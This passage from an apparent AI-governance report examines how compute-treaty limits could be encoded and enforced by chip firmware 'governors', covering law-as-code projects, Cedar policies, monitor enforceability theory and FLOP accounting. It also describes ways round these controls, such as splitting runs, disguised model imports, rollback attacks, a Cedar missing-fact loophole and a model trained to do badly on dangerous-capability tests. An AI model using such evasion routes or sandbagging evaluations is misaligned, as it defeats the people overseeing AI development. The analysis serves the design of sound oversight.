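Much of the disagreement was about style. One coder handled an exception for computer programs with a single "not", while another wrote three rules that had the same effect. But some of it was about the law. For "research or study", one coder used a single term and another used eight. An Australian court had considered research and study separately, so the single term may be legally wrong. The Act also lists matters that must be considered when deciding whether a use is fair, and one of the three coders left out the obligation to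 consider them.

Both experiments were tiny, and the sections of the Act changed between conditions, so the effect of the meeting or the monitoring is uncertain. The 87% for monitored groups probably also reflects how well the researchers taught their own approach, since exact agreement on rules was only 18% when the groups worked alone. The scores compare how people wrote the rules, not what the rules do, so two programs could have no rule in common and still return the same verdict in every case. Identical programs might also share a mistake. A more useful test for a treaty would be to run independently written programs on thousands of invented training runs and count how often their verdicts differ.

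Australia's "robodebt" system matched data automatically to find people who had supposedly been overpaid welfare. Legal errors in the code led the government to claim hundreds of thousands of debts that people did not owe, and the class action settlement was worth more than A$1.8 billion, as Witt and colleagues recount. The system averaged a person's yearly income across fortnights, although entitlement depended on actual income in each fortnight. START's fixed warhead numbers were a cruder approximation, but both sides had agreed to them in the treaty, whereas no statute authorised robodebt's averaging.

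### When the order of the steps changes the result

A law can be clear in every sentence and still allow more than one program. Italy's electoral law divides 245 proportional seats among 27 constituencies. In each constituency, a party or coalition first receives the whole-number part of its share, and the leftover seats go to those with the largest remainders. A party or coalition that has already reached its national total can't receive leftover seats. The law doesn't specify when to check those totals, and an earlier analysis by Crafa identified three possible procedures. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) programmed all three and ran them on the votes from the 2022 election to the Chamber of Deputies.

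Under the most natural reading of the text, officials finish one constituency before they start the next and keep a running check on the totals. The result then depends on the order of the constituencies. Reversing the order replaced six deputies with six others, and 1,000 random orders produced 560 different outcomes. In 29% of those orders, the text had no rule for filling one or two leftover seats.

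A second procedure assigns the whole-number shares everywhere before assigning any leftover seats. When applied in the electoral office's order, it left two seats empty. An older Italian law used this method, and seats went unassigned in 1994, 1996 and 2001.

Officials actually follow the third procedure, in which they check once, after allocating the whole-number shares, and remove any surplus with a correction at the end. The order matters only if there is a tie. Coppola's program for this version named the right person for 389 of the 391 seats it covered. Four deputies differed from those chosen under the first reading in the office's usual order, but every party had the same number of seats.

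Coppola calls all three readings admissible, but only as computations. A lawyer might well conclude from the law's history and the constitution that only the third is lawful. In Italy, manuals and long practice settle the choice, but rival states would have no shared practice to rely on when a treaty began.

Which jobs a compute cap allows can also depend on their order. Suppose successive training runs on an old, openly released model count towards one limit of 10^23 FLOP, and developers have used 8 × 10^22 of it. One company wants to add 1.5 × 10^22 and another 10^22. Either job fits alone, but together they exceed the limit, so the governor that checks first permits its job and the other refuses. The treaty would need a rule for this, such as a queue or a separate allowance for each developer.

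Official testing doesn't always catch such gaps. Coppola cites an electronic vote count in New South Wales where the legislation was ambiguous about one step and the official specification contradicted its own pseudocode. The certified software followed the faulty reading and changed the result of a council election.

### Which laws have gone into code well?

In 1986, Marek Sergot and colleagues wrote the British Nationality Act as a logic program, which is the best-known early success in turning law into code. Much of the Act suits this approach because citizenship often follows from a chain of facts, such as where a person was born and whether a parent was a citizen. Coppola credits their work with showing that translating law into code exposes hidden imprecision.

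Catala, a programming language for statutes, continues this approach. Its developers have a lawyer and a programmer write the code together, and they place each piece of code directly beneath the legal passage it implements so the lawyer can check it one passage at a time. According to Coppola, the same group has compiled the French tax code into a verified program.

Tax law is well suited to being turned into code. Wiles (2026), in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explains that tax software works because its inputs are mostly numbers, the reasoning is mostly arithmetic, the facts are already digital, and each piece of evidence links back to a document. Cheating mostly happens before the software runs, when people sort real events into accounting categories.

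Witt and colleagues recommend teams that combine knowledge of the legal subject, statutory interpretation and programming. The team reads each provision in light of the whole Act and its purpose, and marks vague terms for a human to decide. It then tests the code by entering the facts of decided cases and checking that the program reaches the court's result. Experienced coders reportedly manage only four or five pages a day, and many burn out.

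A new treaty has no decided cases, but its negotiators could write a few hundred hypothetical ones and attach them to the text with agreed answers. For instance, they could agree on whether a run of 6 × 10^23 operations in FP32 breaks a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Every implementation would have to reproduce these answers, and writing the examples would also reveal disagreements before anyone signed. Mathematical proof can't replace the examples. As Guintchev and colleagues point out, it can show that a program matches its formal specification, but not that the specification matches what the lawmakers intended.

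### Can language models do the encoding?

Language models can produce a first draft quickly, but the published tests used models that are now old. Horner, Mateis and colleagues (2025), in *From Legal Texts to Defeasible Deontic Logic via LLMs*, gave several models the complaint-handling rules from an Australian telecoms code, which experts had already turned into 52 formal rules. One of the best set-ups, GPT-4o with extra training on similar passages, wrote 45 rules, of which 36 fully matched the experts'. Some of the other nine may have been valid, because the scoring penalised correct details that the experts had left out.

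The models were bad at keeping terms consistent. They gave the same 15-day deadline different names in different clauses, so a program would treat it as several unrelated facts. In another case, a rule allowed a company to close a complaint once it had complied with certain other clauses. No other rule established that the company had complied, so the permission could never take effect.

Wiles found errors that are harder to notice. In a small test of GPT-4, a model from 2023, three of four translations ran and looked correct but encoded the wrong rule. Two of them imposed a duty on the wrong people.

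Today's models would probably do much better on both tests, though no comparable study of 2026 models is known. Even a perfect coder would have to choose a reading when the text allows several. Models may be most useful for finding these ambiguities, since they could independently translate a clause into code many times and search for training runs on which the versions disagree. The negotiators could then decide those cases themselves.

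### Is a compute cap easier to encode?

The arithmetic of a compute cap is simpler than that of most tax law, and "10^24 FLOP" is much more precise than "fair dealing". The technical clauses might fill only a few pages, so coding speed would hardly matter. Negotiators could also draft the text and the code together and change any definition that proved impossible to compute, whereas most of the projects above started from a finished law.

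The facts are harder to establish for AI chips than for tachographs or tax. A tachograph only has to detect whether the vehicle is moving, and tax authorities can compare a person's return with records from employers and banks. A governor has to determine whether a computation is training, and the MIRI draft's definition of training leaves several cases open. If tax is a guide, states that want to cheat will misdescribe the computation rather than falsify its FLOP count.

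Mistakes in encoding a treaty are also harder to correct. A driver can challenge a fine in court, and software makers can apply the ruling to later cases. Rival states may not accept any common court, so an ambiguity could remain until they negotiate a correction. Until then, a blocking policy would enforce whichever reading the programmers chose on every chip that had it installed.

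## What can a policy language for AI chips express?

The choice of policy language limits which treaty clauses can be encoded. A policy language has three parts: the facts a rule can use (such as a FLOP count or a signed date), the operations that combine them (such as addition, comparison and "and"), and the actions that follow (such as permitting a job, refusing it or signing a certificate). A clause can't be encoded in full if it needs a fact, operation or action that the language lacks. For example, "Developers must report every large run within 30 days" uses only a count, a date and a comparison, but no action available to a chip can make a developer write a report.

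### A treaty limit written in Cedar

Cedar is an open-source language from Amazon Web Services for deciding who may do what in a computer system. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), each policy specifies a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (the target) and conditions. The two policies below encode the MIRI draft's limits of 10^24 FLOP for new models and 10^23 FLOP for models older than the treaty.

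```
permit (principal, action == Action::"Train", resource)
when { context.totalTrillions <= 1000000000000 };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"Train", resource)
when { resource.predatesTreaty &&
       context.totalTrillions > 100000000000 };
```

The totals are in trillions of operations because Cedar stores whole numbers in 64 bits and can't hold anything above about 9.2 × 10^18.

Cedar refuses a job by default, allowing it only if at least one "permit" applies and no "forbid" does. But Cedar ignores any policy that produces an error, including when a fact the policy needs is missing. If a developer loses the record of whether an old model predates the treaty, Cedar drops the second policy, and the first lets the developer train the model up to 10^24 FLOP, ten times its proper limit. It would be safer to write both limits as permits that require the record to exist, so that losing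 it removes a permission. Cedar can also return only "allow" or "deny", so the surrounding software would have to provide a third verdict for undetermined cases.

Cedar's designers kept the language small so that a computer could translate its policies exactly into formal logic and analyse them (*Cedar*, 2024). A solver can then search for a request that one set of policies allows and another refuses. If it proves that no such request exists, the two sets are equivalent. States considering an amended policy could use the solver to find a job whose verdict would change.

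Datalog, an older logic language, allows recursion, so a programmer can define a model's descendants as everything fine-tuned from it or from one of its descendants. A limit on a model could then cover its descendants through any number of fine-tunings. Plain Datalog programs still always finish, because they only combine records that already exist.

Languages designed for law add distinctions that access control lacks. Wiles separates rules that define a status from rules that oblige or permit. In a compute treaty, one rule would define a training run and others would limit it, so an amended definition would apply to every limit. Legal rules also have to cover what happens after a breach. Wiles gives the example of a cottage that must not have a dog or a fence, but must have both a fence and a warning sign if there is a dog anyway. His program can't yet reason about such cases. A treaty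 would need similar rules, for instance on what an owner may do with a model that has already exceeded the limit.

### What can a governor enforce by stopping a job?

Computer scientists have studied what a monitor can enforce if it watches a program run and stops it before a forbidden step. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties. "Safety" has a technical meaning here, which is that some specified bad thing never happens. Let $P$ be the set of acceptable executions, $\sigma$ an execution, and $\sigma_{\le i}$ its first $i$ steps. Then $P$ is a safety property if

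$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i \;\, \forall \tau : \; \sigma_{\le i}\,\tau \notin P$$

In words, every violation occurs by some identifiable step, and no continuation $\tau$ can undo it. A cap of 10^24 total FLOP meets this condition because once a run's total passes the cap, it can't fall back below it.

Schneider gives the example of a rule that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read", and it blocks sending in the second. A governor could use the same design to stop a chip from communicating outside its cluster once it has loaded a restricted model. But Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them obscure, and that the definition of "send" must include them all.

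"Every large model must eventually undergo an evaluation" is not a safety property, because the developer could always comply later. In Schneider's commercial version of this problem, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken payment from doing anything except deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver, since the seller can stop acting.

A requirement with a deadline, such as "Every large model must undergo an evaluation within 30 days", is a safety property because nobody can undo a missed deadline, but a monitor still can't enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A monitor can ban logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block them, but it can't ensure that a request is delivered within three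 time units, because stopping the program doesn't stop the clock.

Treaty drafters can often get around this by turning a duty into a condition on something the developer will want later. For example, a governor can enforce "no further training after day 30 without a passed evaluation". This isn't equivalent to a duty to pass the evaluation, since a developer who already has the model it wanted can skip it. Basin and colleagues also show that if a rule can be written as a machine with a finite number of states, software can test whether the rule is enforceable and, if it is, build the monitor. They prove that no such test can exist for some richer languages.

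Some rules concern more than one execution. Suppose the treaty requires that a compliance certificate reveal nothing about a model except that it complied. Whether a certificate leaks a secret depends on what it would have contained if the secret had been different, and a monitor can't determine that from a single execution. Schneider notes that a stricter rule can be enforced instead. For example, the governor could issue only a fixed message at fixed times, but this would also rule out harmless certificates that contain more detail.

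When several monitors each enforce a safety property on the same program, together they enforce all of those properties. Two blocs that don't trust each other could therefore each supply a governor with its own policy, and a job would run only if both allowed it. But a monitor that blocks everything also satisfies every safety property, so neither bloc could use this theory to show that the other's governor was reasonable.

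### What does holding back the results add?

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can also suppress a program's actions and insert new ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) model such monitors as edit automata in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*. The monitor hides the program's actions from the outside world while letting the program continue as though they had taken effect, then releases them once the whole sequence is acceptable. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

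Suppose a treaty allows only complete sequences in which a developer registers a model, trains it and has it evaluated. The sequence is still incomplete after training, so a monitor that could only stop programs would have to prevent the training. An edit automaton could let the training proceed, keep the finished model encrypted, and release it after the evaluation.

Ligatti and colleagues prove that these monitors can enforce almost any rule under which a compliant program that never ends keeps returning to a compliant state. This covers every safety property that a simple monitor can enforce, and some rules that aren't safety properties. In a busy data centre, however, each new run may start before the evaluation of the last one has finished. The facility as a whole would then never reach a compliant state, and a monitor enforcing a single rule for the whole site would hold back everything,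 so the policy would have to treat each run separately.

Holding back the results also doesn't undo the computation. If the treaty is meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all, even inside an enclosure, the governor must stop the training before it finishes. Some actions only work if they reach the outside world. For example, Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor can't pretend to send an email, wait for the reply, and then decide whether to actually send it. The same applies to a chatbot's answer to a user or a command to a laboratory robot. The monitor may also be unable to insert an action because it lacks the necessary secret key, so a governor couldn't supply an inspector's missing signature.

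For the same reason, the governor can't enforce a rule about how somebody later uses an output. Once the output leaves, the governor has no more steps to observe or stop. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches software for vulnerabilities. The computation can be identical whether the owner wants to repair the flaws or exploit them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) concludes that a chip in a drone could hardly determine that it was flying one, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs.

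Encryption can extend the governor's control a little. If a trained model leaves the chip only in a form that other governed chips can decrypt, those chips' policies can impose conditions on how people run it. But the model's answers must still reach people in readable form. Petrie and colleagues also describe how a developer could train several models within the limits and connect them outside the governed system, sending each question to whichever model handles it best. Each governor would have measured only one permitted model. The researchers expect this workaround to weaken the limits without defeating them, since smaller components should perform worse, and they suggest setting thresholds conservatively.

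### Why not analyse the program before it runs?

Detecting that a job will break the limit before it starts would be better than stopping it after weeks of work, but no analyser can do this correctly for every program. Suppose a developer submits a program that first runs another program, $Q$, and starts a training run of 10^25 FLOP only if $Q$ finishes. An analyser that could always tell whether the submitted program would break the limit could also tell whether $Q$ finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program. Rice's theorem extends this result to every question about what a program computes, except questions that have the same answer for all programs.

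The theorem still allows analysers that work on most programs and return no answer for the rest. Ordinary training code is repetitive, and *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says it is unclear how much the theorem matters for AI workloads. But someone trying to cheat can write a program that the analyser can't resolve. A policy could refuse all unresolved programs, but then honest developers with unusual code would have to rewrite it.

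One way to avoid the problem is to accept only programs in a restricted language. If every loop has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, the analyser can calculate an upper limit on the program's operations before it runs. Another way is for the governor to record what the chip does. The record contains only the branches the program took, so nobody has to predict which ones it will take. A running FLOP count therefore works even for programs that no analyser can predict, but the verdict comes only during or after the job.

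### Should the policy itself be a small program?

Rice's theorem applies to the policy as well as the workload. If the policy is ordinary firmware, states have no general method to determine what it will do in every case. A well-known example of restricting programs so that they can be checked is eBPF, which lets users load small programs into the core of the Linux operating system. Before a program runs, a checker follows its possible paths and rejects it unless it can establish that the program finishes and stays within its permitted memory. The checker also rejects a program if it reaches its limit of a million examined instructions before finishing, so some harmless programs are rejected. Bugs in the checker have also let harmful programs through.

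A policy language could easily express a compute cap. It might not be able to express a program that recognises disguised training, especially one that uses a large neural network. FlexHEG's designers want the governor to run general-purpose logic so that states can add kinds of check that nobody has thought of yet. That generality makes it harder for states to limit future policies. For example, they might want a permanent guarantee that no update will force chips to report to a foreign authority. Petrie and colleagues explain that this requires a formal language for rules, a definition of "phoning home" in that language, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update. The language must be general enough to be useful but simple enough for people to work out what would count as a backdoor. Petrie and colleagues think this is probably not feasible for early versions.

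A compromise would be to write the legal rules in a small language and use general firmware only to produce the facts they refer to. The rules would then be short and analysable. However, most of the difficulty in the MIRI draft was in classifying a job as training, and the firmware would still have to do that. A state could read `kind == TRAINING` in the policy and still not know which jobs the firmware would label as training.

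### Four ways to supply the facts

*Technical Options* describes four ways for a governor to learn about a workload, and each makes different rules possible.

With audited logs, the governor stores hashes of the chip's memory at random moments. The developer later gives auditors the full contents of memory at those moments, along with the code and data needed to show how each memory state led to the next. Auditors can apply almost any rule that a skilled engineer can judge, including vague ones such as a ban on "novel" training methods. The policy only has to check that a signed audit exists. It can't block the audited job, because that job has already run.

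Automatic scanning leaves the developer's code unchanged and works from measurements such as power, memory use and traffic between chips. It suits rules about quantities the governor can measure directly, such as the number of chips in a cluster. For more abstract properties, it provides only a probability. A policy could refuse jobs that have a 90% chance of being reinforcement learning, but the parties to the treaty would then have to accept a known rate of errors. A state that could read the classifier could also adjust a forbidden job until it passed. *Technical Options* suggests running improved classifiers on old logs, so that a cheating state would also have to fool future versions.

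Rules can be much more exact when the developer declares a compute graph, which lists each operation (such as a matrix multiplication) and each transfer of data. The governor checks this list against what the chip does. A rule can then refer to how many operations contributed to a result, which approved datasets went into it, or whether a certain kind of training step occurred.

Under the fourth approach, developers can use the chip only through a restricted programming framework. The framework might require a model's size as an input, which makes a size cap trivial to check. It can also enforce a ban by omitting the command for a forbidden operation. But it also excludes legitimate techniques that its designers didn't foresee, so a treaty that relied on a framework would regulate how people write AI software as well as how much computing they use.

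### Declaring a computation in advance or as it runs

*Technical Options* recommends compute graphs as the main target for ambitious research. A developer can declare a graph in two ways. The first, a static declaration, describes the whole computation before it starts. The governor can refuse a job whose planned total is too high before it runs, and check that the chip follows the plan for any job it accepts. This works for a calculation with a fixed sequence of steps. It fails for a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each piece of data to different parts of the network depending on its content, because nobody knows the exact route in advance.

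In a dynamic declaration, the developer's software declares each operation as the chip performs it. This can describe any workload, but the governor may not discover a violation until the job is partly done. A treaty could require both a declared maximum at the start and a dynamic record during the run. The governor would refuse any job whose declared maximum was above the treaty limit, and stop any job that exceeded the maximum it declared.

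Either kind of declaration could be false, so the governor needs to check it, for instance by recalculating a random sample of the results. *Technical Options* suggests a governor about as powerful as one of the 192 main processing units on Nvidia's Blackwell chip. If it rechecked one operation in 192, chosen unpredictably, the chance of missing all of $k$ false declarations would be

$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{192}\right)^{k}$$

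For 1,000 false declarations this is about 0.5%. The calculation assumes that the governor reads the true contents of memory, so a cheat who could feed it false readings would escape the check.

Each governor can keep its own record but not a copy of every other governor's, because the record is small for one chip but very large for a cluster. *Technical Options* estimates that a chip runs about 10 kernels (small programs such as a matrix multiplication) per second, and that each takes about 1 kilobyte to describe. That comes to 10 KB/s per chip, 1 GB/s for 100,000 chips and 10 GB/s for a million. Over a 90-day run, one chip would produce about 78 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary drive, while 100,000 chips would produce about 7.8 million gigabytes.

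For a rule about total FLOP, governors can pass along a short summary and update it as they go. A rule about the overall pattern of a computation is harder to check, because the evidence may be spread over thousands of records, none of which looks unusual alone. In reinforcement learning, for example, some chips may generate answers while others do the training. The governors would have to analyse the graph jointly, perhaps each time the developer saves a copy of the model.

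### Lists of permitted and forbidden workloads

A policy can list the workloads it allows or the ones it forbids. The governor can apply a permit list by comparing hashes, because it only needs to recognise a workload. A ban list requires it to determine whether an unfamiliar program does something forbidden, which brings back the problem of analysing programs. Because new programs won't be on either list, the governor will block harmless ones under a permit list and run dangerous ones under a ban list.

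Petrie and colleagues propose a permit list of common workloads that authorities would sign as safe, such as running a popular model with certain safeguards or a standard scientific simulation. Most chips that only run finished models could then operate without a licence, and owners would apply for one if they wanted to develop something new. This division seems sensible because companies that serve a model to customers may run the same program for months, while researchers change their code every day.

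The entries must be narrow. If a list permitted PyTorch, a general toolkit for building AI models, it would permit nearly any AI computation, because the user's own script determines what PyTorch does. An entry would have to cover the program, the model and the settings together. Permanent approval is also risky, since people may discover that a model is dangerous long after its release. And a state that could sign its own entries could exempt itself from the treaty.

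A governor can read a policy's parameters, such as thresholds, dates and lists of approved hashes, from a separate file, so that states can change them without changing the code. Reviewers can check a new number much more quickly than new code. *Technical Options* suggests that changing a parameter within an agreed range could need fewer signatures than changing the whole system.

But changing a single parameter can have a large effect. Lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^12 FLOP would stop almost every AI job in the world, so the agreed range matters. Some parameters don't have a meaningful range. A classifier's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them how changing them would affect its output. Adding one hash to a permit list could authorise an enormous training run. A treaty should probably treat changes to a classifier's numbers or a permit list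 as changes to the code, even though both are technically data.

### Which treaty aims can a policy express?

The table ranks five typical aims from easiest to hardest.

| Treaty aim | Facts that the rule needs | What the policy can express |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on a cluster's speed | Chip types, and which chips exchange data | The whole aim, for governed chips |
| Cap on total FLOP | Operation counts that travel with the data | The whole aim, once the treaty defines what counts |
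| Limit on reinforcement learning | A compute graph covering all the chips involved | A pattern of operations that usually indicates it |
| Passed evaluation | A test, a score and proof of which model took the test | That the model passed, not that it is safe |
| No harmful purpose | The user's intentions and later conduct | Only a condition that an official has approved the job |

A speed cap is easiest because the governor needs only current information. If the governor controls the encryption keys for a chip's traffic, it can share them only with an approved set of chips. *Technical Options* estimates that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power. A cap on total FLOP requires a record of past computation, but checking it still means comparing two numbers. Aarne and Petrie consider caps on inputs such as FLOP, model size and data "relatively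 feasible".

To enforce a limit on reinforcement learning, the governors must recognise a training method. *Technical Options* estimates about four person-years of work for basic checks, such as counting FLOP, and ten or more to explore sophisticated ones such as this. Even a perfect check might not achieve much. Petrie and colleagues doubt that knowing only that a developer used reinforcement learning is very useful, since current research can't reliably link training methods to how safe a model is.

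The rule for an evaluation can be as short as `score < limit`, and the governor can prove that the right model took the test. But a developer might train the model to do badly on a test of dangerous abilities. Aarne and Petrie say a cap on capabilities would need tests that hold up against a determined adversary, which nobody yet has. It would help to keep the questions secret from the developer, which a governor could do by running an encrypted test. But the signing states would have to approve the test first, and the developer is likely to be a company in one of those states, so the questions could still leak to it.

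FlexHEG's designers, Petrie and colleagues, share some of these doubts. They doubt that a chip could check every rule by itself, partly because malicious intent isn't a technical property that a chip can observe. Many safety properties of advanced models also can't yet be defined precisely enough for a chip to test them when the developer is trying to cheat.

For such cases, they propose instead letting a representative of the other side examine the detailed records in a controlled setting and leave with only what that person can remember. They suggest an AI agent might eventually do this, with a much stronger guarantee that it would share nothing beyond its main conclusion. The policy would then only have to check the reviewer's signature.

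## Which limits need the chip to remember past computation?

The governor can check a stateless rule, such as a cap on operations per second, from present measurements alone. To check a stateful rule, such as the EU's limits on driving time, it needs a record of the past. Under a cap on total FLOP, the same job may be legal or illegal depending on how much computation has already gone into the model. The MIRI draft's limit on cluster size is stateless, but its training bans are stateful because Scher and colleagues define them by the amount of training computation.

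| Limit | Memory | Clock | What other states must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations per second | The chip type's certified speed | None, or a short timer if the governor measures the rate | The rating or the counter |
| Bandwidth out of a group of chips | None | A short timer | That the group has no other links |
| Number of connected chips | A list of approved chips | None | The secret keys of every chip in the group |
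| Quota per chip per month | A count that survives power cuts | A calendar | That nobody can restore an old count or speed up the calendar |
| Total FLOP behind a model | A log that travels with the model | A calendar, if outside data has to wait | Every governor that contributed, and the checks on outside data |

Even a governor with only stateless rules has to keep its keys and policy version through a power cut. But these change a few times a year, while a count of operations changes constantly.

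A limit on the number of connected chips can rely on encryption. *Technical Options*, Part II of the flexHEG series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes the steps. The operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each governor looks up the public keys of the chips on its list, creates a random session key for its own output, and sends that key only to those chips. Other chips couldn't decrypt the data. To enforce a cap of 128 chips, the governors would not set up a larger network. However, someone who extracts the keys from one chip can read or imitate the traffic of the chips that send it data.

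### Why a quota on each chip is not enough

The simplest limit that needs memory is a usage allowance for each chip. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) presents a design that existing chips might receive as a firmware update. A regulator signs a licence that lets a particular chip run for a set number of clock cycles, such as 10^15. The chip checks the signature, records the licence's number as used, counts down as it works, and stops at zero unless it has another licence. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a licence for 10^15 cycles would last about six days.

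Clock cycles measure how long a chip has been running, whatever it was doing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes licences that instead allow a set number of operations or memory transfers.

Neither version can replace a cap on the total compute used to train a model, which requires a count kept for each model across all the chips it uses. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out that a developer can split a large run into pieces that each stay under the cap. Lowering the cap doesn't solve this. An H100 working at about 10^15 FLOP/s, the rate assumed in the MIRI draft, performs 10^21 FLOP in 12 days. A cap of 10^21 FLOP per chip would stop 1,000 chips from exceeding a combined 10^24, but a developer with 2,000 chips could still exceed it. The same cap would also cut off any chip that had spent 12 days answering customers'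 questions.

### How thousands of chips can keep one count

Petrie and Aarne sketch a way to do this. They assume that each governor sits on the only path in and out of its chip and can count the chip's operations from the moment it powers on.

1. The operator switches every chip off for long enough to erase its memory, then switches it on again.
2. Each governor creates a new session identifier for itself and sets its own count to zero.
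3. Before a chip sends data to another chip, its governor sends its whole log. The log lists every source that may have contributed to the data, with a FLOP count for each.
4. The receiving governor adds any new sources to its own log. If a source is already there, the governor keeps the higher of the two counts.

Let $L_i(s)$ be the count that chip $i$'s governor holds for source $s$. When data arrives from chip $j$, the governor updates every entry and can then calculate the total $F_i$:

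$$L_i(s) \leftarrow \max\big(L_i(s),\, L_j(s)\big), \qquad F_i = \sum_s L_i(s)$$

Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If each chip kept a single tally and added every tally it received, B would report 3,000. A would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, counting its own work twice. One more round trip, with no new work, would raise A's tally to 13,000. Chips in a training run exchange results constantly, so the tally would soon be useless.

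With separate entries, B's log contains 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A already has 2,000 for itself, so it adds only B's entry, for the correct total of 3,000. Keeping the highest value for each source is safe because a source's count never falls during a session, so the lower figures in an old message that arrives late change nothing.

Each entry takes 16 bytes for the identifier and 12 for the count. Twelve bytes can hold numbers up to about 8 × 10^28, while a standard eight-byte integer would overflow near 2 × 10^19. Outside data needs a 32-byte hash instead of these two fields. A million sources therefore take 28 to 32 MB, close to Petrie and Aarne's estimate of roughly 30 MB.

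But each source is a session, not a chip, so restarts add entries to the log. Petrie and Aarne mention that Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. If every interruption had restarted all the chips with new identifiers, the log would have grown to about 7.5 million entries, or 210 MB.

A chip can easily store a 30 MB log but may not be able to send it often without using much of its network bandwidth. Putting the log in front of 1,000 messages a second would use 30 GB/s, almost a third of the capacity of a fast network card. Petrie and Aarne consider 30 MB insignificant next to the gigabytes that chips exchange, but that depends on how often chips send the log. They suggest that intermediate nodes could summarise groups of chips. This works if each group always appears as the same single source, since otherwise the double counting returns.

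A chip can keep computing during a long transfer, so the governor adds a margin to its own count before it sends the log, and halts the transfer if the chip exceeds that margin. The error this introduces doesn't build up, because the receiving governor keeps the highest value instead of adding successive values.

When a model leaves the cluster, the governor attaches a signed certificate containing the log. Another cluster can load the model with its certificate and continue the count.

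### What if the data comes from outside?

Data from outside the governed chips arrives without a log, and it may have taken a lot of computation to produce. For example, it could be a half-trained model disguised as ordinary training data. If outside data counted as zero past computation, an owner could reset any model's total by exporting the model and importing it again.

Petrie and Aarne propose two remedies. One is an audit, in which the governor records the data's hash and size, and an auditor who has inspected the data signs a statement that people produced it. The auditor might check only random samples and their sources. This is demanding because text written by an AI model can look like text written by a person. Reading the data may not be enough, so the auditor has to establish where it came from. Ansari lists distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's output,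 among the known ways around compute thresholds.

Small amounts of data could enter without an explanation, as long as the governor keeps a running total. Even at one gigabyte a day, a 140-gigabyte model with 70 billion parameters could enter in less than five months.

The other remedy is to accept outside data only after a delay. An auditor could confirm that they saw the data's hash at least three months earlier, or the hash could appear that far back in a public blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to backdate. Data that old can't contain the results of last month's run. Petrie and Aarne think a delay of seconds might be enough to stop separate clusters from working on one model at the same time. That looks optimistic for training methods designed to exchange results only occasionally.

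They give the example of a system that halts every workload at 10^26 FLOP and imposes a three-month delay. A developer who wanted to reach 10^27 FLOP would need at least 27 months, because ten segments have nine gaps between them. They instead calculate ten restarts and at least 30 months, but a tenth wait would apply only if the original training data were also new, and the developer could prepare that data in advance.

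The computing time adds to this delay. On 100,000 H100s at the rate used above, each segment takes about 12 days, so the whole project would take about 31 months instead of four. The same cluster could rotate through eight models during the gaps and eventually take all of them past 10^26. The delay therefore slows each model's training without capping its total computation. If the treaty is meant to ban training past 10^26, it needs audits for any import large enough to contain a model.

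### How does a count survive a power cut?

The count of total computation behind a model is fairly easy to protect. Switching a chip off erases both the data in its memory and the count for that data. A saved copy of the model has its own certificate, which the governor can tie to the copy's hash. An owner who goes back to an older copy gets a lower count, but that count is correct because less computation went into that copy.

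A quota is harder to enforce because an owner whose chip has used most of its monthly allowance can restore last week's record and regain the operations used since then. Security researchers call this a rollback attack. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian et al., 2025) illustrates it with a program that blocks an account after ten password attempts and keeps the count on a disk. An attacker who repeatedly crashes the program and restores the old disk gets unlimited attempts. Like an outdated policy, the old record still has valid signatures. After a restart, the program can't distinguish the attack from an ordinary crash.

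The usual defence is again a monotonic counter, a hardware counter that can only go up. Whenever the governor saves its record, it raises the counter and includes the new value in the record. If the value in the record is lower than the counter at start-up, the governor knows the record must be old. The record can then stay in ordinary storage, and only the counter and the keys need protected memory.

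However, many counters wear out. *CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) compares several types, and the lifetimes below follow from its figures. SGX is Intel's system for protected programs, and a TPM is a small security chip found in many computers.

| Counter | Writes before it wears out | Time per write | Life at one write a second | Life at one write a minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel SGX | 1.05 million | 80–250 ms | 12 days | 2 years |
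| TPM | 300,000 to 1.4 million | About 25 ms | 3 to 16 days | 7 months to 2.7 years |
| Protected block in flash storage | 4.3 billion | About 20 ms | 136 years | Over 8,000 years |
| Four servers that keep counters for one another | Unlimited | 1–3 ms | Unlimited | Unlimited |

Writing less often makes the counter last longer, but it lets an attacker erase the record of any computation since the last write. With one write an hour, an attacker could hide up to 3.6 × 10^18 FLOP per H100. It would be safer if the governor deducted each hour's operations before the hour began, so that the owner would lose some allowance in a crash.

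Under Petrie's scheme, the chip marks a licence as used when it starts using it, and loses whatever is left when the power goes off. Petrie suggests recording used licences in one-way fuses, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and six-day licences, the chip would run out of fuses in under two years, so each licence would have to cover more work. Alternatively, the chip could avoid keeping a record by sending the regulator a fresh request, containing random data, to sign every time it starts. The regulator could then block any restart by not replying.

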